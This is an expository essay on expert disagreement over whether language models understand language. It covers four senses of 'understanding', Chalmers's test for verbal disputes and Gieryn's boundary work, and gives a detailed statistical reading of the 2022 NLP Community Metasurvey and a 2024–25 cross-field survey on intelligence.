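# Expert disagreement about what language models understand: how it is measured and explained

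## What the experts disagree about, and how disagreement can be studied

A language model is a computer system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Researchers in computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology disagree about whether these systems understand the language they produce and whether they reason (draw conclusions through intermediate steps). Even people who know the same systems well and accept the same test results give opposite answers.

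What experts believe, why they believe it, and whether they are right are separate questions. A survey can show that half of a profession holds a view without showing why. People's training or interests may explain why they hold the view, but that explanation doesn't establish whether it is true.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) explain how these models work. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "To be or not to", for example, "be" gets a high probability. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the error. It repeats this across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. To write, the model adds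 a probable token and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The dominant design is the transformer, which has an "attention" mechanism that lets the calculation for one token draw on other relevant tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can link "it" to "class".

A model at this stage continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. They also train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a system does nothing but predict tokens just because developers trained it to predict them, a mistake they call the redescription fallacy. The training goal does not specify how the system reaches it. Whether the system's method counts as "understanding" depends on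 what the word means, and researchers use it in at least four senses.

### Four senses of "understanding"

In April 2022 Google presented PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, and showed it explaining jokes. Google's researchers had written the jokes themselves to make sure they were new, according to The Next Web (2022), although the jokes used familiar devices such as wordplay and reversed expectations. In one, printed by Infobae (2022), the question is how a zebra differs from an umbrella, and the answer is that one is a striped animal related to horses while the other keeps the rain off. PaLM explained that this is an anti-joke, because the listener expects a funny answer and gets an obvious one. The explanation is correct, but did PaLM understand the joke?

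A person who uses "understand" to mean *competent performance* will want to know whether the model gets such things right, on new jokes as well as old ones. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls this *functional understanding* and defines it roughly as the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. Tests can measure it, but a system may pass a test for the wrong reasons. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of argument comprehension. Researchers then found that certain words, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When they removed those cues, BERT did little better than chance.

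The same doubt applies to whether models understand jokes. In *Pun Unintended* (2025), models told puns from non-puns with an average accuracy above 83% on existing collections. Accuracy fell by 15% on new examples that used language patterns common in puns, and by 50% on sentences that the researchers had subtly altered to mimic puns. Understanding measured this way is a matter of degree, and it varies with the joke and the model. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), models explained puns on one spelling with two meanings better than puns on words that only sound alike, and larger models were far more likely to give a good explanation.

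*Grounding* is the connection between words and what they refer to. PaLM had never encountered the things its words refer to, such as zebras or rain. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the general problem in 1990 with a dictionary. Someone who knows none of its words can keep looking them up forever without connecting any of them to things. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text has the same problem, and illustrated it with an octopus listening in on an undersea cable. Other researchers answer that people, too, refer to many things they have never met. A child who has only heard of zebras can still talk about them, because the child learned the word through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who have seen zebras. As Millière and Buckner report, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this account to language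 models, provided that the models count as members of the language community. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) finds no consensus on which kinds of meaning the statistics of text can capture alone.

An *inner model* of a subject is a set of internal states that mirrors the subject's structure and that the system uses. The best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that researchers trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to "flip" a piece, the model's next moves changed to ones legal on the altered board. However, later work suggests that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent procedure.

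*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) divides this sense into three tiers. At the lowest, a model connects different descriptions of one thing; at the next, it connects things into facts about the world; at the highest, it finds a compact principle behind many facts. The paper's example of the lowest tier is an internal "feature" in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is evidence that the feature helps produce the output, rather than merely correlating with it. For the zebra joke, a researcher using this sense would look for an internal state that represents the listener's expectation and check whether changing it changes the model's explanation.

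*Conscious grasp* is the experience of getting the joke. Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Yet 67% of American adults in a survey they cite attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. A table in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists extensive behavioural evidence on linguistic understanding but records no agreed measure of consciousness.

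Whether a model that explains jokes understands them depends on the sense of "understand", as two experts' reactions show. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz that he had always treated explaining why a joke is funny as a criterion for whether machines really understand. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* reproduces the remark, and Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* identifies PaLM as the system that met the criterion. The psychologist Elson (2025), in *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?*, grants that modern models can usually explain simple puns plausibly, but holds that they understand nothing of what they produce because they reconstruct statistical regularities in what people have written.

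Hinton and Elson could agree on everything PaLM wrote about the zebra joke and every fact about its training, and still disagree about whether it understood the joke. They also disagree about how well models explain jokes. Hinton found the chatbots "very good" at it, while Elson writes that models regularly fail when a joke depends on ambiguity or on knowledge of the world. More testing could narrow this second disagreement.

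### The two camps in 2022 and 2023

Mitchell and Krakauer, both at the Santa Fe Institute, described the debate as it stood when ChatGPT was new. They write that AI researchers had, until shortly before then, broadly agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed as people do, but that large language models led some researchers to disagree.

Those who credited the models with understanding pointed to the quality of the text and to scores on standard tests, where PaLM often equalled or surpassed people. They also noted that models improved as developers made them larger, and some concluded that size alone would lead to human-level intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, wrote that such systems understand a wide range of concepts "in a very real sense". Critics of this camp were accused of "AI denialism".

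Their opponents answered that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning, since they had no experience of the world and no mental models of it. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it trained. Another scholar thought intelligence and agency were the wrong categories for a language model, because it is more like a library than a reader. People in this camp, too, explained the other side's belief, attributing it to the Eliza effect, the human tendency to see a mind behind even slight signs of conversation. The effect is named after a simple 1960s chatbot that many users believed understood them. In a 2022 survey, language processing researchers split almost evenly, 51% to 49%, on whether a text-only model could ever understand language in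 some non-trivial sense.

Mitchell and Krakauer thought the models of the time lacked humanlike understanding, which in their view rests on concepts, the compact mental models of causes that people build from little data. Their historical comparison is the move from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity, in which each account was shorter and explained more than the one before. A language model seemed to work the other way, by storing correlations on a scale no person could manage. If those correlations let it do everything that concepts let people do, however, "shortcut" might not be a fair name for them. But they also suggested that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems. Large statistical models would have the advantage where a problem needs vast recorded knowledge, and people would have it where knowledge is scarce and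 causes are clear.

The proposal accommodates both camps, but if a system that lacks concepts may count as having a different kind of understanding, someone has to say what would count as having none. Because tests designed for people may mislead when a machine takes them, Mitchell and Krakauer called for new tests and for ways of probing the mechanisms inside models. Researchers have since done a good deal of that probing, including the work on Othello-GPT and the Golden Gate Bridge, and the models have changed greatly. In 2026 Millière and Buckner still called the debate starkly polarised, and in November of that year Antipov (2026), in *А ИИ вообще разумен?* ("Is AI intelligent at all?"), reported on five scientists who could not agree on what to count as intelligence.

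### When a dispute is about a word

If there are several kinds of understanding, the camps may partly be talking about different things. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to check in *Verbal Disputes*, which begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and his friends quarrel over whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. The friends agree about where the man and the squirrel were. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. The same sentence may therefore start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another.

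His test is to ban the disputed word and have the parties try to state their disagreement without it. If they can find a remaining disagreement that was part of the original one, the dispute was more than verbal. When they are arguing over what something *is*, they can give each definition its own label, use the labels in place of the word, and ask what they still disagree about.

Two researchers who disagree about whether PaLM understood the zebra joke can clarify their dispute by restating their views without the word "understand" or any synonym. They might find they disagree only about the word, because they both accept that PaLM explained the joke correctly and would do as well on most jokes of the type, that its words connect to zebras only through what people have written, that some of its internal states track what the joke is about, and that it felt no amusement. Or one of them might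 predict that a small change to the joke would produce a confident and wrong explanation, while the other expects PaLM to still explain it correctly. An afternoon of testing would help settle that disagreement, since it is about what PaLM can do.

Real disputes often survive a ban on the disputed word. *Beyond World Models* (2025) collects remarks by two prominent AI researchers who both tie understanding to an inner model of the world. Yann LeCun suggested in 2022 that such models may be what lets animals and people outperform machines. Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that Othello-GPT had persuaded him that language models build them, and so understand the world to some extent. If "has an inner model of the world" replaces "understands", the two still differ over what machines have achieved. But one of them may have a more demanding kind of model in mind, such as one that supports planning. Chalmers's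 method allows them to ban the new term too and see whether they still disagree.

The test has limits. Some words may be so basic that people cannot express their disagreement without them, so having nothing left to argue about once the words are removed does not prove that the dispute was empty. Chalmers's own example is a language with a single moral term, and "conscious" could be a similar case. The choice of word can also have practical consequences. Whether an act counts as torture matters even to people who agree on exactly what happened, and a hospital told that a system "understands" medicine may trust it too much. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that calling a dispute merely verbal amounts to declaring it over, which is a good reason to use the label cautiously. Some research traditions also differ so much in their concepts and standards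 of evidence that they share no test. Philosophers of science call this incommensurability.

### Counting opinions

Chalmers's test applies to two people in conversation. Researchers use surveys to find out how opinion divides across a profession, and the results depend on who responds and which questions they answer.

A survey questions a *sample* to learn about a larger population. Suppose a field has 10,000 members, a surveyor draws 500 names at random, and all 500 reply. If 51% of them say yes, the share in the whole field is very probably between about 47% and 55%. That margin accounts only for chance in which names are drawn, not for *self-selection*, the bias that arises because people choose whether to answer. Suppose 1,000 researchers are evenly split on a question, and 40% of those who would say yes reply, but only 20% of those who would say no. The survey would get 200 yeses and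 100 noes, showing 67% support for a view that half the researchers hold. Inviting ten times as many people would produce the same 67%, with a smaller and more misleading margin of error.

*Question wording* matters even more when a word has several senses. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 30 think models understand language in every sense, 40 think they understand it only in the sense of performing competently, and 30 think they don't understand it at all. If asked whether models understand language "in some sense", 70 would say yes, but only 30 would say yes if asked whether models understand it "as people do", even though the researchers' views are the same in both cases.

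The surveys use two measures of association. One is the *Spearman correlation*, which measures how closely two rankings match, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). For example, a survey might rank five researchers by how often they use language models, and again by how strongly they agree that the models understand. If the people in places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for use come 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for agreement, four of them have moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4. The formula is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is that sum and n is the number of people. Here it gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, a close match. With only five people, a high value proves little, because shuffling the second ranking at random would produce 0.8 or more about once in fifteen tries.

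*Cramér's V* is a similar measure for categories that have no order, such as academic fields, and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that 60 of 100 model builders say yes to a question and 40 of 100 linguists do. If field made no difference, each group would have 50 yeses and 50 noes, so each of the four counts is off by 10. Squaring each gap, dividing it by the expected 50 and adding the results gives 8. Dividing that by the 200 respondents and taking the square root gives a V of 0.2. With more than two fields and more than two answers, one also divides by one less than the smaller of those two numbers before taking the square root. Even with this gap of 20 percentage points, someone who guessed each person's answer from their field would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. V also doesn't explain the gap, because builders and linguists differ in age, in how much they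 use the models and in who pays them, as well as in field.

### Who may judge

Counting experts requires deciding who counts as one, and researchers disagree about that too. Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, distinguishes scientific controversies over the meaning of concepts from those over the relations between disciplines, and notes that disagreement about a field's boundaries can divide a department over hiring. The standard tool for studying such disputes is the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's concept of *boundary work*. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists themselves draw the line between science and non-science, whereas philosophers had long looked for the features that separate the two. He used the term for the descriptions of science by which scientists claim authority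 or money for some people and withhold it from others.

He found that it served three purposes. Scientists may want to expand their authority into areas that others control, as the physicist John Tyndall did in Victorian Britain against both the Church and the engineers. They may want to protect their autonomy. In 1982, for example, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences separated basic research from its applications, which placed the blame for military technology reaching the Soviet Union outside the universities. The third purpose is to expel rivals.

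Gieryn's case of expulsion is phrenology, the doctrine that the bumps on a skull reveal a person's mental faculties. Its champion in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe, was popularly regarded as a man of science. The city's anatomists and their allies tried to end that reputation by arguing that his religious and political aims spoiled his objectivity and that his theory was too vague to test. The philosopher William Hamilton did test one claim, that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. They also disagreed about who was fit to judge. Combe told audiences to observe nature for themselves, while Hamilton thought the public too ignorant to follow the details and challenged Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on the doctrine. Combe lost the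 dispute, and was refused both the chair of logic at Edinburgh University and permission to form a phrenological section of the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

The anatomists had positions to defend, and the evidence about the cerebellum also supported them. Gieryn does not accuse the people in his cases of bad faith, and showing that someone is doing boundary work does not show that the boundary is in the wrong place. His later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, reports no stable criteria that always separate science from non-science. He expected scientists to use the same style of argument between disciplines, though his three cases from 1983 all concern the boundary between science and non-science.

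Several professions can claim to judge whether language models understand. Model builders know how the systems were made and can examine their internal workings, although Mitchell and Krakauer remark that even they have limited intuitions about systems of this size. Linguists have spent decades working out what knowing a language involves, and some of the best tests of models come from that work, such as checking whether a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". Philosophers study what makes a word refer to something, and the answer determines whether a given experiment is relevant to grounding. Psychologists are practised at inferring a hidden ability from behaviour and at noticing when good performance has another cause. None of these skills covers all four senses of understanding.

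Whether a survey finds a majority can depend on which experts it recruits. In the earlier invented example, 60% of builders and 40% of linguists say yes. A survey with nine builders for every linguist would find that 58% of experts believe in machine understanding, while one with nine linguists for every builder would find 42%.

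## The 2022 survey of language-processing researchers

The 51% to 49% split over whether a text-only model could ever understand language comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computer science that builds systems to handle human language, such as translation programs and chatbots. Eleven researchers, all then or recently at American universities, ran the survey in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023). They took the idea from David Bourget and David Chalmers, who had polled their fellow philosophers on open questions in the field and also asked philosophers to predict the results.

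### Who answered, and how

The organisers wrote 32 statements of opinion about the field, on subjects from peer review to the risk of catastrophe. They tested drafts on about 26 people from computer science and linguistics departments, who told them which statements seemed leading or unclear. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The scale had no neutral point because the organisers wanted people to say which side they leaned to. They told anyone whose answer was "it depends, leaning negative" to choose "weakly disagree". Respondents who could not take a side at all could say that they knew too little or that the question was ill-posed, or decline to answer.

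The published percentages exclude people who took no side and count weak and firm answers together. A figure such as "51% agreed" probably includes many researchers who were nearly undecided.

Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers since 2019 in the main conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body. The results include only these 327. The organisers counted 6,323 people who met that condition, so the results cover about 5% of the target group.

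The 327 respondents chose to take part and were not a random sample. The organisers advertised on Twitter, emailed the association's members, handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin, wrote personally to prolific authors and promised $10 to charity for each response. About 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, and about three quarters used Twitter to follow or join discussions of NLP. Academics made up 73% of the sample and people in industry 22%. Self-selection could have biased the results in either direction, and the direction can't be determined from the answers.

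Respondents answered *meta-questions* after each group of statements, predicting what share of the target group would agree with each statement. They chose from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The organisers calculated the average prediction by counting each band as its midpoint, so a choice of 40–60% became 50%.

### The question about understanding

Respondents split evenly on the statement "Some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ..." Here, "generative model" means a language model.

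Nearly every phrase in the statement makes it easier to accept. It requires only that one text-only model, which need not exist yet, could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given as much text and computing power as it needs. A researcher could therefore agree while believing that GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, understood nothing. If the statement is read literally, the 49% who disagreed took the stronger position, because they were rejecting every possible text-only model, of any size, in every non-trivial sense of understanding.

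At most 51% of respondents therefore thought that the text-only models of 2022 understood language. The true share could have been much lower, but the organisers did not ask about this directly.

The survey's designers also deliberately left "understand" undefined, because any definition would have struck some respondents as wrong and might have settled the question in advance. Respondents were to go by how they thought the field *should* use the word. Many complained that this made the questions harder and said they wanted a definition, though only 3–5% marked any of the questions about understanding as ill-posed. Each answer therefore combines a view of what a system could learn from text with a view of what the word should mean. One respondent might have agreed with competent performance in mind, and another disagreed with grounding in mind, while both expected the same behaviour from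 future models. Their dispute would be verbal in Chalmers's sense, and the survey cannot show how many of the disagreements were of this kind.

Responses to two neighbouring statements suggest what people meant. One statement was about a multimodal model, which learns from images, sensors or the control of devices as well as from text. Agreement was 67% for this statement, compared with 51% for the text-only version. The difference suggests that about a sixth of respondents, or more, thought text-only models couldn't understand language because they lacked grounding through perception or action. A third disagreed even about the multimodal model, so a lack of perception can't have been their only objection.

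The other statement was that text-only tests could, in principle, measure how well a model understands language, and only 36% agreed. Anyone who takes understanding to mean only competent performance on written tasks should have agreed, so most respondents probably did not use the word that way. Michael and colleagues compare the 36% with the 51% and suggest that some researchers think a model could learn things from text that text alone could not measure.

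### How the condition got lost

The shortening began in the paper itself, whose charts label the statement "LMs understand language" (LM for language model) and whose abstract reports an even split on "whether language models understand language". The first version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) notes that respondents saw only the full sentence, not the label. The abstract therefore reports the result under a different question from the one respondents answered.

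Mitchell and Krakauer quoted the whole statement and explained that it was about what models could ever do in principle, though they gave the number of people behind the percentages as 480 instead of 327. *Where AI researchers agree*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, included the condition about data and computing power when describing the half who agreed, but reported that the other 49% "see no signs of this". That wording implies that these respondents were describing existing systems, when they had been judging what was possible.

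Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard went further in a 2023 research paper, *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*. They reproduced the statement, then wrote that half of the community was willing to attribute non-trivial understanding to large language models, while the other half put the appearance of understanding down to the Eliza effect. The survey had no question about the Eliza effect. The mistake probably comes from Mitchell and Krakauer's article, which Christiansen and colleagues cite for the survey figures. That article presents the Eliza effect as an argument of the sceptics in the paragraph just before the one about the survey.

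Christiansen and colleagues then tested the question experimentally. They compared how 21 models arrange words internally with how the same words are arranged in WikiData, a large database of facts. In general, the larger the model, the better the two arrangements matched. With the best model, more than six in ten test words landed among the 50 nearest candidates out of 4,000. They concluded that language models partly understand language in a non-trivial sense. The result is evidence about inner models, since it concerns how a system relates one concept to another. It would not have given respondents a reason to switch if they had disagreed on the grounds that text cannot connect concepts to the world.

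Press reports distorted another of the survey's statements more. It said that decisions by AI systems could *plausibly* cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% of respondents agreed. Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field, included the figure in 2023. IT-Online, repeating material from the company Atlas VPN, then told readers that more than a third of experts believe AI "will cause" such a catastrophe. The *Fortune* headline, *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’* (Bove, 2023), kept the "could" but presented the figure as the finding of a Stanford report. "Plausible" can mean anything from barely possible to likely. The other answers suggest that many respondents meant something near the weak end, since 23% thought both that such a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP research would do more good than harm in future.

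### Who agreed

Men were more likely than women to agree that a text-only model could understand language (58% to 37%). The gap between regions was larger, with 61% agreeing in the United States and 31% in Europe. Men were also more likely to think that text-only tests could measure understanding (43% to 21%). Women were more likely than men to think that the field would need explicit linguistic structure to solve some of its important problems (65% to 42%).

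The reason for the 30-point difference between Americans and Europeans is unclear. Michael and colleagues report each characteristic separately, so their figures can't show whether the gap between men and women would persist among people who live in the same country and do the same kind of work. The figures also can't show whether academic discipline predicts the answer, because all 327 researchers published in the same field. Respondents did report their subfields (39% worked on machine learning for NLP, 17% on linguistic theory and cognitive modelling), but the published correlations with personal characteristics don't include subfield. A later survey across research fields compared disciplines.

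Despite the large regional gap, where respondents lived only weakly predicted their individual answers. Americans made up 58% of the sample, and 61% of them agreed. Since 51% of all respondents agreed, the rate among non-Americans must have been about 37%. Guessing "yes" for every American and "no" for everyone else would have been right about 62% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing "yes". The Spearman correlation between living in the United States and agreeing was +0.22. The strongest correlation between any personal characteristic and any answer was −0.25, between working in industry and agreeing that private firms have too much influence.

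### What a different mix of countries would do

Although 58% of respondents lived in the United States, only 35% of the association's members did in 2021. Since Americans were the more favourable group, their surplus raised the overall figure. A rough correction keeps the rate of agreement in each group as it was and changes only the size of the groups:

- In the sample: 0.58 × 61% + 0.42 × 37.2% = 51%
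- With the members' share of Americans: 0.35 × 61% + 0.65 × 37.2% ≈ 46%

Weighting the American and non-American responses to match the association's membership turns the slim majority into a minority, but this result depends on several assumptions. The association's members must be representative of the 6,323 recent authors, whose countries of residence the organisers did not know. Within each group, the people who replied must resemble those who didn't, and the two groups must have taken a side at the same rate. The non-American respondents must also be representative of the non-American members, but they were not, since residents of Asia and the Pacific were 8% of the sample and 26% of the membership.

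Treating Europe as a separate group deals with part of this last problem. Since 61% of respondents in the United States and 31% in Europe agreed, roughly 45% of those elsewhere must have agreed. Weighting the three groups by their shares of the membership (35%, 29% and 36%) again gives a total of about 46%. But in that calculation, some 26 people in Asia and the Pacific represent a quarter of the association. The organisers had tried to find more by posting the survey on the Chinese messaging service WeChat and writing individually to many of the most-published authors, including many in Asia, with little success.

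Michael and colleagues decided against such a correction. They had no reliable figures for the target group, and so few replies from some regions that giving them more weight would mostly have amplified noise. They also suspected that the few people in Asia who answered an American survey were unlike their colleagues who had not, so correcting for geography could make a hidden bias worse. These are good reasons not to replace 51% with 46%, but the recalculation is still useful for checking how far the 51% can be relied on. Even in a perfectly random sample of 327 people, the margin of error would be about five points either way, so the survey could not establish which side had the majority. Opinion was closely divided under both calculations.

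### Beliefs that go together

Respondents' other opinions predicted their answers to the question about understanding better than gender or country did. People who thought that a text-only model could understand language were more likely to regard recent large models as significant steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the breadth of human ability. They were also somewhat more likely to believe that scaling up existing techniques, with bigger models, more data and more computing power, would solve practically any important problem in NLP. The correlation was +0.30 for the statement about scaling and +0.42 for the one about AGI, the highest for any statement in other parts of the survey. The organisers left AGI undefined too.

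They were less likely to believe that:

- the field would need explicit structure from linguistic theory, such as grammatical categories or diagrams of meaning, to solve some important problems (−0.38)
- the field focuses too much on scale (−0.35)
- researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science (−0.30).

Opinions about understanding were thus tied up with opinions about what the field should study, which is a dispute in its own right.

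If two yes-or-no questions each divided people evenly, a correlation of 0.42 would mean that 71% gave the same answer to both, compared with 50% for unrelated questions. The survey's four-point scale makes the real calculation more complicated, but this approximation is about right. All the correlations above are weak to moderate, and all are well beyond what chance would produce in a sample of this size, where anything over 0.11 is statistically significant.

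To look for larger groupings, Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis. They turned each answer into a number from −1 for "disagree" to 1 for "agree" and coded personal characteristics as zeros and ones, which gave 101 numbers for each respondent. The method finds the weighted sum of these numbers on which people differ most, called the first component. The share of the total variation that it captures shows how well a single line describes all the respondents. In a survey with two questions, the first component would capture all of the variation if everyone who agreed with one disagreed with the other and vice versa, and about half if the answers were unrelated.

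In this survey, the first component captured 11.7% of the variance. The five opinions with the most weight in it were, in order, that text-only models could understand language, that multimodal models could, that the carbon footprint of training is not a major concern, that the field does not focus too much on scale, and that linguistic structure is not necessary. Michael and colleagues called this component "scaling maximalism". This informal name is a little misleading, because the statement that scale will solve practically everything is not among those five, and few respondents agreed with it.

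Michael and colleagues refer to "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions but warn against sorting people into them. The first component explains 11.7% of the variation, far more than the roughly 1% expected if all 101 numbers varied equally and independently, so the pattern is real. But two solid camps would have produced one dominant component, and this one leaves 88% of the variation unexplained. The next component, which relates to concern about fast progress, explains 5.5%, and it takes 34 components to reach 80%.

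About 51% of respondents thought that a text-only model could understand language, and 72% thought that the field focused too much on scale. These figures add up to 123%, so at least about 23% of respondents must have held both opinions, which supposedly belong to opposing camps. Only 17% thought that scale would solve practically everything, so most of those who thought machine understanding was possible must have rejected scaling maximalism as the survey stated it.

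### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Respondents predicted, on average, that 47% of their colleagues would agree that scaling up established techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. This was the largest gap between prediction and actual agreement in the survey. Michael and colleagues call such mistakes about what others in the field believe *false sociological beliefs*. The table lists shortened versions of the statements most relevant to understanding, with the predictions for each.

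| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Some important problems will require structure from linguistic theory | 50% | 38% |
| Some important problems will require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts | 51% | 37% |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% |
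| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Some text-only model could understand language, given enough data and computation | 51% | 49% |
| Some multimodal model could do so | 67% | 60% |
| Text-only tests can, in principle, measure understanding | 36% | 47% |

On the central question, respondents predicted that 49% of their colleagues would agree, and 51% did. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers know the question is controversial, and that a writer who assumes either answer will lose much of the audience. Respondents were less accurate about related beliefs, overestimating their colleagues' enthusiasm for scale and underestimating their interest in linguistics.

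A young researcher who misjudges colleagues' views may avoid a topic they seem to look down on, even though most of them would welcome the work. Others may spend pages defending a view that hardly anyone disputes. One possible cause of these errors is that the most outspoken researchers, especially on social media, are not typical. Respondents who called themselves completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, while those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5.

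Some of the gaps may arise because people who have no idea what others think tend to guess near 50%. Such guesses are more accurate when opinion is evenly divided than when it is lopsided, whatever the guessers know. This tendency could account for part of the error about scale, and could also make the prediction about understanding look better informed than it was, since actual opinion was near the middle. It cannot explain the predictions about linguistics. Half of the respondents thought that linguistic structure would be necessary, but the average guess was 38%. On whether linguistics or cognitive science would inspire a leading system, the average guess was on the wrong side of 50%. These gaps are smaller than the one about scale, but they are better evidence of a real misperception.

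The sample might also explain the gap between predicted and actual agreement, because respondents were predicting the views of all recent authors and only 5% of those authors replied. Enthusiasts for scale may have been less likely to reply, particularly if they worked in industry. But for the prediction of 47% to be correct for the whole group, the authors who did not reply would have to agree at nearly three times the rate of those who did, which is possible but would require a very strong bias.

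People's predictions of how others will answer can sometimes help show who is right. In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed that when a crowd disagrees about a fact, the answer that proves more popular than people predicted is more likely to be correct. They reasoned that people who know the truth often know that the mistake is common and predict accordingly, while people who are mistaken expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Michael and colleagues mention the rule with caution, since it works best for facts that an informed minority already knows, and its record on forecasts is mixed. Applied to the survey, it would favour respondents who value linguistics over those who believe in scale. It gives almost no guidance on the question of understanding, because the answer was only two points more popular than expected.

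### After 2022

All of these figures describe opinion before ChatGPT. When Michael and colleagues published the final version in 2023, they wondered how far views had shifted, since some researchers had by then described OpenAI's GPT-4 as a step toward AGI. They also pointed out that newer models had improved through new training techniques as well as scale. This makes it hard to judge in hindsight whether the 17% were right, because the statement they accepted was about scaling up the techniques of 2022. Also in 2023, Perrault of the AI Index told Perry of *IEEE Spectrum* that the numbers were about a year old and that it would be interesting to see them now.

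Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. The nearest later figure comes from *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), which found that 29% of 303 researchers from several fields considered current systems intelligent. The difference between this figure and the 2022 survey's 51% is not evidence of a decline, because different groups answered different questions, the first about what a future model could do and the second about current systems.

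## The 2024–25 survey across research fields

The 2022 survey covered only one field. Between November 2024 and January 2025, about two years after ChatGPT appeared, Højer and three colleagues from two Copenhagen universities surveyed researchers in several fields. They asked mainly about intelligence, with language understanding as one item on a list. Researchers in different fields described intelligence in much the same way but disagreed about whether current systems have it.

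### Who answered

The survey drew 303 complete responses. The largest groups worked in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics, which overlaps heavily with NLP. Others came from cognitive science, philosophy, psychology and other fields. About 240 respondents worked or studied in academia and 59 in industry. Most respondents worked in north-western Europe or North America.

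The organisers posted the survey on Bluesky and LinkedIn, sent it to mailing lists in several fields and shared it with research groups they knew. Nobody knows how many people saw it, so there isn't even a rough response rate like the 5% for 2022. In the invitation to one mailing list, *What do we even mean by 'intelligence'*, Heinrich also asked in the subject line whether the word applies to ChatGPT. This subject line probably appeals to people who already have an answer, though it could attract both enthusiasts and sceptics.

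Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it. Many left after the questions about themselves, when the questions about intelligence began. Højer and colleagues think this shows that even interested researchers find it hard to say what they mean by "intelligence". Some may also have left because they consider the word useless, in which case the survey would overstate how much researchers in their fields agree.

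### What counts as intelligence

Højer and colleagues used other literature to reduce a well-known collection of 72 definitions of intelligence to ten criteria, each with a one-line explanation. Respondents ticked those that were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". The most popular were generalization, or successfully handling new types of data and situations (86%), adaptability, or coping with new environments and tasks (83%), and reasoning, or logical inference (83%). Embodiment, or a physical presence in the world, came last with 23%. The list also included language understanding, creativity and consciousness, which respondents were to interpret for themselves. Language understanding was ticked by 57% and consciousness by 35%.

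None of the ten criteria was significantly more popular in one field than in another. The only significant differences were between career stages. Postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) rarely chose embodiment, and students rarely chose interaction with an environment.

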